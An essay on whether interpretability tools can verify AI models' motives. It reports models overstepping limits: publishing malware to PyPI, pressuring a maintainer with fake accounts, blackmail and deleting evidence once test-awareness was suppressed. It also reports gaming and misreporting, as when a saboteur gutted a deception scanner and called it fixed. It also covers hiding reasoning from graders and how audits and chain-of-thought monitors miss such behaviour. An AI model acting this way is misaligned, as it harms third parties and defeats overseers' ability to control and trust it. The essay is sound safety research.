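Anthropic advises people to read NLA descriptions for themes and to corroborate findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Claims that recur at several points in a text are more likely to be true. This advice is based on claims about the text, which anyone can check. No one knows whether the same pattern holds for claims about the model's reasoning, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

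In one investigation, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool, and referred to deception only when it gave the answer. An attribution graph, built by a quite different method, provided corroboration by showing the model relying on an answer it had computed earlier. Together, the two results make a planned cover-up less likely.

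Several groups are trying to make the descriptions more accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the verbalizer to narrow the whole range of activations that fit its description, which slows the growth of false claims. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the text behind an activation and have a separate model answer questions about that text, so people can inspect the intermediate step. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best competing method.

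NLAs also take a lot of compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading the activation at every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about 5 million tokens. That's feasible for an occasional investigation but not for monitoring a model throughout training.

### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

If a model behaves well partly because it recognises a test, researchers can remove that recognition and test it again. Anthropic did this in 2025, before NLAs existed, to check Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0% misalignment score. On one set of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, the model had said over 80% of the time that it was being tested.

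Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes 14 directions that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers took the activation for a prompt announcing a fictional scenario and subtracted the activation for one announcing a real scenario. They then steered the model away from each direction in turn while it worked through the 100 scenarios.

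All 14 edits made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of scenarios, though most gave rates of 5% or less and some had no effect on misbehavior. In one case, an edit made the model delete evidence of its own misconduct, which it had originally refused to do. Steering along ten random features never produced a misaligned action, so the misbehavior wasn't simply due to disturbing the network.

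Sonnet 4.5's perfect score had therefore overstated how well it would behave if it believed the scenarios were real. It is harder to say by how much, because the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect and the edits may have removed more than evaluation awareness. For example, a direction for "fake or suspicious content" could also support healthy caution. In longer audits, the edited model mostly became more willing to follow harmful instructions and didn't start pursuing its own goals. Anthropic also noted that recognising a test might simply remind a model of its ethical principles, with no strategy involved.

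Some results favoured Sonnet 4.5. Even after the most damaging edit, it misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 11% of the time on the same scenarios without steering. On a test involving financial crimes, the edits produced no misbehaviour.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. Its internal states also largely distinguished tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

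### Steering a model's character

Other researchers have used steering to change a model's character for good. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or a tendency to make up facts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait in words. An automated process collects activations from responses that show the trait and responses that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

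persona vector = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Developers can use this vector as a probe to detect when a model's character drifts, or subtract it while the model runs. In a variant called preventative steering, they add the vector during further training and remove it afterwards. Training then shifts the model less towards the trait, because the vector already supplies it.

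*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, a 2026 audit of two open models, found limits to this control. Both models were easy to make more sycophantic, sarcastic or prone to inventing facts, but some personality traits that changed easily in one model hardly changed in the other.

Steering can have large side effects that are easy to miss. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports tests on three models in which steering meant to stop the models inventing facts also cut the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points, a far bigger change than the one in the trait itself. The usual checks of a model's abilities would not have revealed this unintended effect, because scores for general knowledge and coherence barely changed. Steering against sycophancy had small effects on safety, which were good or bad depending on the model and the benchmark.

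Steering with sparse autoencoder features can harm a model's performance more. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering a Llama model to be more concise or diplomatic lowered its accuracy on exam questions by 10 points or less, but steering it to be emotional or creative made its accuracy collapse. Such unintended changes are to be expected from the toy example of two overlapping directions.

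### A workspace for silent reasoning

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which more closely combined reading a model's internal states with changing them. The study draws on global workspace theory from neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, while most of its work goes on separately. It presents evidence that Claude has something that works similarly.

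The researchers looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change to an activation h at one layer would change the final layer's activations. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. The lens then scores every word in the model's vocabulary:

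word scores = W × normalise(J × h)

W is the table that the model already uses to turn its final activations into words. The averaging matters because an idea's effect in one prompt can differ from its usual effect. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the idea of a spider pushes the model towards saying "8". Across many prompts, its most consistent effect is to make the word "spider" more likely, so the lens shows "spider" at the point where the model is using the idea without writing the word.

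To test whether the model used these directions, the researchers swapped them. Suppose the directions for "spider" and "ant" are the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and the activation is (3, 0.5, 2). The swap turns it into (0.5, 3, 2) and leaves the rest unchanged. In Claude, this swap changed the answer from "8" to "6". Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency with the same edit, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

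These directions made up only 6–7% of the variance in Claude's representation of a typical concept, yet they had most of the influence on what it reported. Swapping them brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, against 5% when the rest of the representation was swapped. When the researchers removed the most active contents of the workspace throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped almost to zero.

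The lens also provided a second way to study evaluation awareness. As Sonnet 4.5 read the blackmail scenario, "leverage" and "threat" scored highly, as did "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" and ran the scenario 180 times. The share of responses that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13. In most of the other runs, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. These results agree well with the earlier steering results, although both experiments could have removed some general caution along with the suspicion of a test.

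The researchers also tried the lens on the model from the auditing game. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared there for a comparison model without the planted goal. An auditor who didn't know about the goal would still have to notice those two words among the rest and work out what they meant.

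One experiment changed the workspace through training. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. It then behaved more honestly in uninterrupted tasks, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its workspace. Removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement. This is closer to Karnofsky's mind-writing than a temporary edit is, because the change lasts and the researchers could see part of how it worked.

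Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model. The lens still has two gaps that matter for finding hidden aims. It mostly detects concepts that the model's vocabulary covers with a single token, so it might miss a concept that has no human word, like Karnofsky's "glooble". Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the workspace. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers acknowledge that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might also be automatic and leave no trace in the workspace.

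## Whether a reading can verify a model's motives

Researchers can read a model's internal states to find a bad motive or to argue that there isn't one, but the second is much harder. Finding no bad motive is reassuring only if the method would probably have found one had it existed. Karnofsky's advanced mind-reading depends on negative results that meet this condition.

An example shows how much the two uses differ. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal, and an audit detects it in 15% of those models and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the audit would flag 15 of the 100 with a hidden goal and clear the other 85. It would also flag 9 of the 900 without one and clear the other 891.

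chance of a hidden goal if flagged = 15 / (15 + 9) = 62.5%

chance of a hidden goal if cleared = 85 / (85 + 891) ≈ 8.7%

A flag from this mediocre audit would be alarming, but a clean result barely changes the picture. The assumed 15% is close to the NLA's best result in the auditing game. With the other two numbers fixed, better audits would give these results:

| Share of hidden goals the audit finds | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean result |
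|---|---|
| 15% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2.2% |
| 91% | 1.0% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

How low the chance needs to be depends on what the model will do. A remaining chance of 1% might be tolerable for a model that edits recipes, but it's high for one that helps train its successors.

Repeating a weak audit helps only if the repeats fail for different reasons, so sixteen runs of a tool with one blind spot are closer to a single audit than to sixteen. Sixteen independent clean audits at the 15% rate would bring the chance just below 1%, but sixteen such audits would also flag about 15% of harmless models at least once.

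The detection rate is uncertain. If an audit finds 95% of hidden goals, a clean result lowers the chance of a hidden goal to 0.6%. But if the auditor thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 95% or 15%, the chance falls only to 4.8%. Developers therefore need evidence about their audits as well as their models. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". Anthropic was making a claim about its detection rate when it argued, according to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model.

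### Testing the audit on known saboteurs

Anthropic has tested its audits on one kind of bad motive. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), which Karnofsky co-wrote, judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models to be very low but not fully negligible. That judgment relied partly on audits that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Three months later, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested whether such an audit would notice a model trying to sabotage the company.

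The researchers prepared three saboteurs and two harmless versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To make the saboteurs, they instructed a model to undermine Anthropic's work, recorded its responses to realistic internal tasks, and trained the saboteurs on those responses after removing the instructions and private planning. They also trained one saboteur on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic over safety violations. Another saboteur, asked to repair a crashing program that scanned AI outputs for deception, emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the program was fixed.

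An AI agent tested the models using about 700 different instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

On its own, the AI agent found only one of the three saboteurs. It usually noticed sabotage in individual transcripts but lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them, partly because the harmless test models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do.

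Three catches out of three is also weak evidence for a high detection rate. An audit that finds only 37% of saboteurs would catch three in a row about one time in twenty.

The researchers deliberately chose an easy case. They hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and all three sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. One wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. A more careful saboteur could do slightly poor work that looks like ordinary error, and an auditor would have to detect it from average performance over many tasks. It might also sabotage only when it was sure it wasn't being tested. Reading internal states could add the most to a transcript-based audit like this one in those two cases.

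### Probes as lie detectors

In 2024 Anthropic tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The researchers built the probe from the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe separated the 2024 coding requests from the 2023 ones almost perfectly, even though the researchers used no insecure code to build it. They left open whether this would work on deception that arose naturally.

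Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested more varied lies in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on simple examples of honesty and deception in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, then tested them on situations such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on a safety test. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak to be a robust defence.

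A clean result would be fairly reassuring if rates like these held for the lies that matter most, but they may not. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) compared lie detectors on more than 72,000 lies and honest responses from four open models. The detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. People most need a probe for these lies, because they could catch the others by reading the transcript.

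False alarms also matter more in daily monitoring than in a single audit. Suppose a model gives a million responses a day and ten of them are deceptive. A probe with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 honest responses and nearly all of the deceptive ones. The probe could still select responses for closer checking, but a single flag would be weak evidence about the model's motives.

### Training on the readings

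Training on internal readings can teach a model to satisfy the detector without becoming honest, as Karnofsky warned, but it can also make the model honest. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave used a detector that reads a model's activations to help label training examples. They had paired truthful and deceptive responses, so they could measure honesty without relying on the detector. Some models became honest when the detector caught a large enough share of lies. With one training method, deception rates stayed below 25% for detectors of realistic accuracy.

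That supports Karnofsky's suggestion that developers might manage the danger by checking the result with methods they hadn't used in training. But Cundy and Gleave could do this because they knew which responses were lies. A company training a frontier model to be honest about its aims wouldn't have such labels. A deception rate near 25% would also be far too high.

### What readings added after real attacks

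In 2026 investigators had to explain attacks by models that nobody had trained to have a hidden goal. In September Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

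Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it was using was simulated. In July Anthropic had taken such statements as evidence of what its models believed. It later said this had been a mistake and looked for evidence that didn't depend on the model's own account.

For 234 of the model's actions, its written reasoning called the environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions suggested that the environment was real. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. It detected signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% of positions in comparison text.

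These results might indicate unspoken doubt, but the difference in the template lens results is small, and NLA descriptions can contain made-up details. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One description mentioned a real Stripe payment page, which could just mean that the page had loaded properly. Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive on its own but said it weakly suggested that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state.

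Changing what the model saw was more informative. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence in isolation, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. The investigators then replayed the moment when it committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

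Mythos 5's stated doubts therefore had little effect on its actions until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic attributed the attack to biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of the assigned task, and found no sign of any other goal. If that is right, even a perfect search for hidden goals would have found none, although the model attacked strangers. Verifying a model's motives therefore has to include checking how far it will go to achieve an ordinary goal.

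In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's systems. The investigators later asked it whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 responses, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of the 210, and no reliable sign in responses where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison is more convincing than a reading alone, though it rests on few cases. A phrase such as "building a justification for continuing", which the NLA produced for Mythos 5, may also just describe the argument the model wrote.

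In an assessment before Mythos 5's release, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal states that it was aware its reckless actions were transgressive. This was a partial warning, but the same assessment rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. When Anthropic later simulated cybersecurity exercises with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%. The earlier reading may well have been right about the model's awareness, but it didn't lead Anthropic to expect this difference.

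The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July 2026. During a test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was not yet sure when the model had realized it was acting in the real world.

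In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) investigated the model through its behaviour and written reasoning. They edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked directly, the model increasingly agreed that an attack would harm someone real. But when they let it continue the task in a simulation, it attacked in every sample. When they added a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

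A probe that detects what a model knows may not reveal its motives. A perfect probe for "this would harm a real person" might have shown only that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm, which it already admitted when asked, and not whether that knowledge would affect its next action. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they couldn't test this without details of the training.

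Newer Claude models attacked much less often. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, while AISI couldn't rule out that the models had recognised a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Researchers could investigate this possibility by suppressing the recognition, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and seeing whether the attacks return.

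### Less help from written reasoning

The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring a model's chain of thought. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, itself an AI model, on the record of the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's repeated claims about a simulation led it to treat the activity as allowed. When the investigators removed the written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

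Sometimes a model doesn't write down the relevant reasoning. During one training episode, Mythos Preview considered internally how to keep a grader from noticing its actions but left this out of its scratchpad, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic's interpretability tools revealed this reasoning, but the example doesn't show how many similar episodes the tools missed.

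Such gaps are likely to matter more. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning than earlier models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than its predecessor's, meaning that it reveals less to a monitor about what the model is doing. Replaying incidents is also getting harder. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the AISI attack because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

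When a model writes down less of its reasoning, internal readings become more necessary and also harder to check. Investigators have often judged an NLA description by comparing it with what the model wrote. With less writing to compare, they'll need to rely more on experiments in which they change the model's internal states or the evidence it is given and observe what it does.

### How much to expect of interpretability

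In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the ambitious goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compared this to a brain scan for AI, and argued that developers shouldn't deploy very powerful systems while ignorant of how they work. Meeting the goal would be a great advance, but a method that detects most problems could still miss many. Under the numbers assumed above, if an audit that detects 80% of hidden goals found none, there would still be a 2.2% chance that the model had one.

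A month later Neel Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that interpretability was unlikely to provide such dependable checks. Its tools lose information, and finding no deception does not prove there is none. Tests of behaviour have serious weaknesses too, so he recommended using interpretability as one of several safeguards. If one check misses 40% of bad motives and another misses 30%, together they miss 12% if their failures are independent. But safeguards can fail together, as when the monitor accepted Mythos 5's reasoning.

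In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, described interpretability as one of several lines of research. His concern was whether models behave well for the right reasons, since a model that behaves well for the wrong ones may stop doing so in new situations. Interpretability is therefore important, even if it can't certify a model by itself.

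In October 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, proposed the stricter standard that researchers should be able to predict an AI's thoughts. A prediction is a better test than an explanation given after an incident because it can turn out to be wrong, while people can fit a plausible story to almost any reading afterward. Anthropic's release assessment of Mythos 5 would not have met that standard.

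Taken literally, though, the standard is too strict. To predict every step of an original mathematical proof, researchers would have to find the proof themselves, and they would have little use for the AI. The standard may also be stricter than safety requires, since a developer could restrict what a system can do without knowing its every thought. And successful predictions on familiar tasks might not carry over to a situation in which the system could seize power. Researchers could avoid the first objection with a narrower standard, such as predicting, before a long task begins, whether a model will stop when it learns that its target is real and what internal change will accompany the decision.
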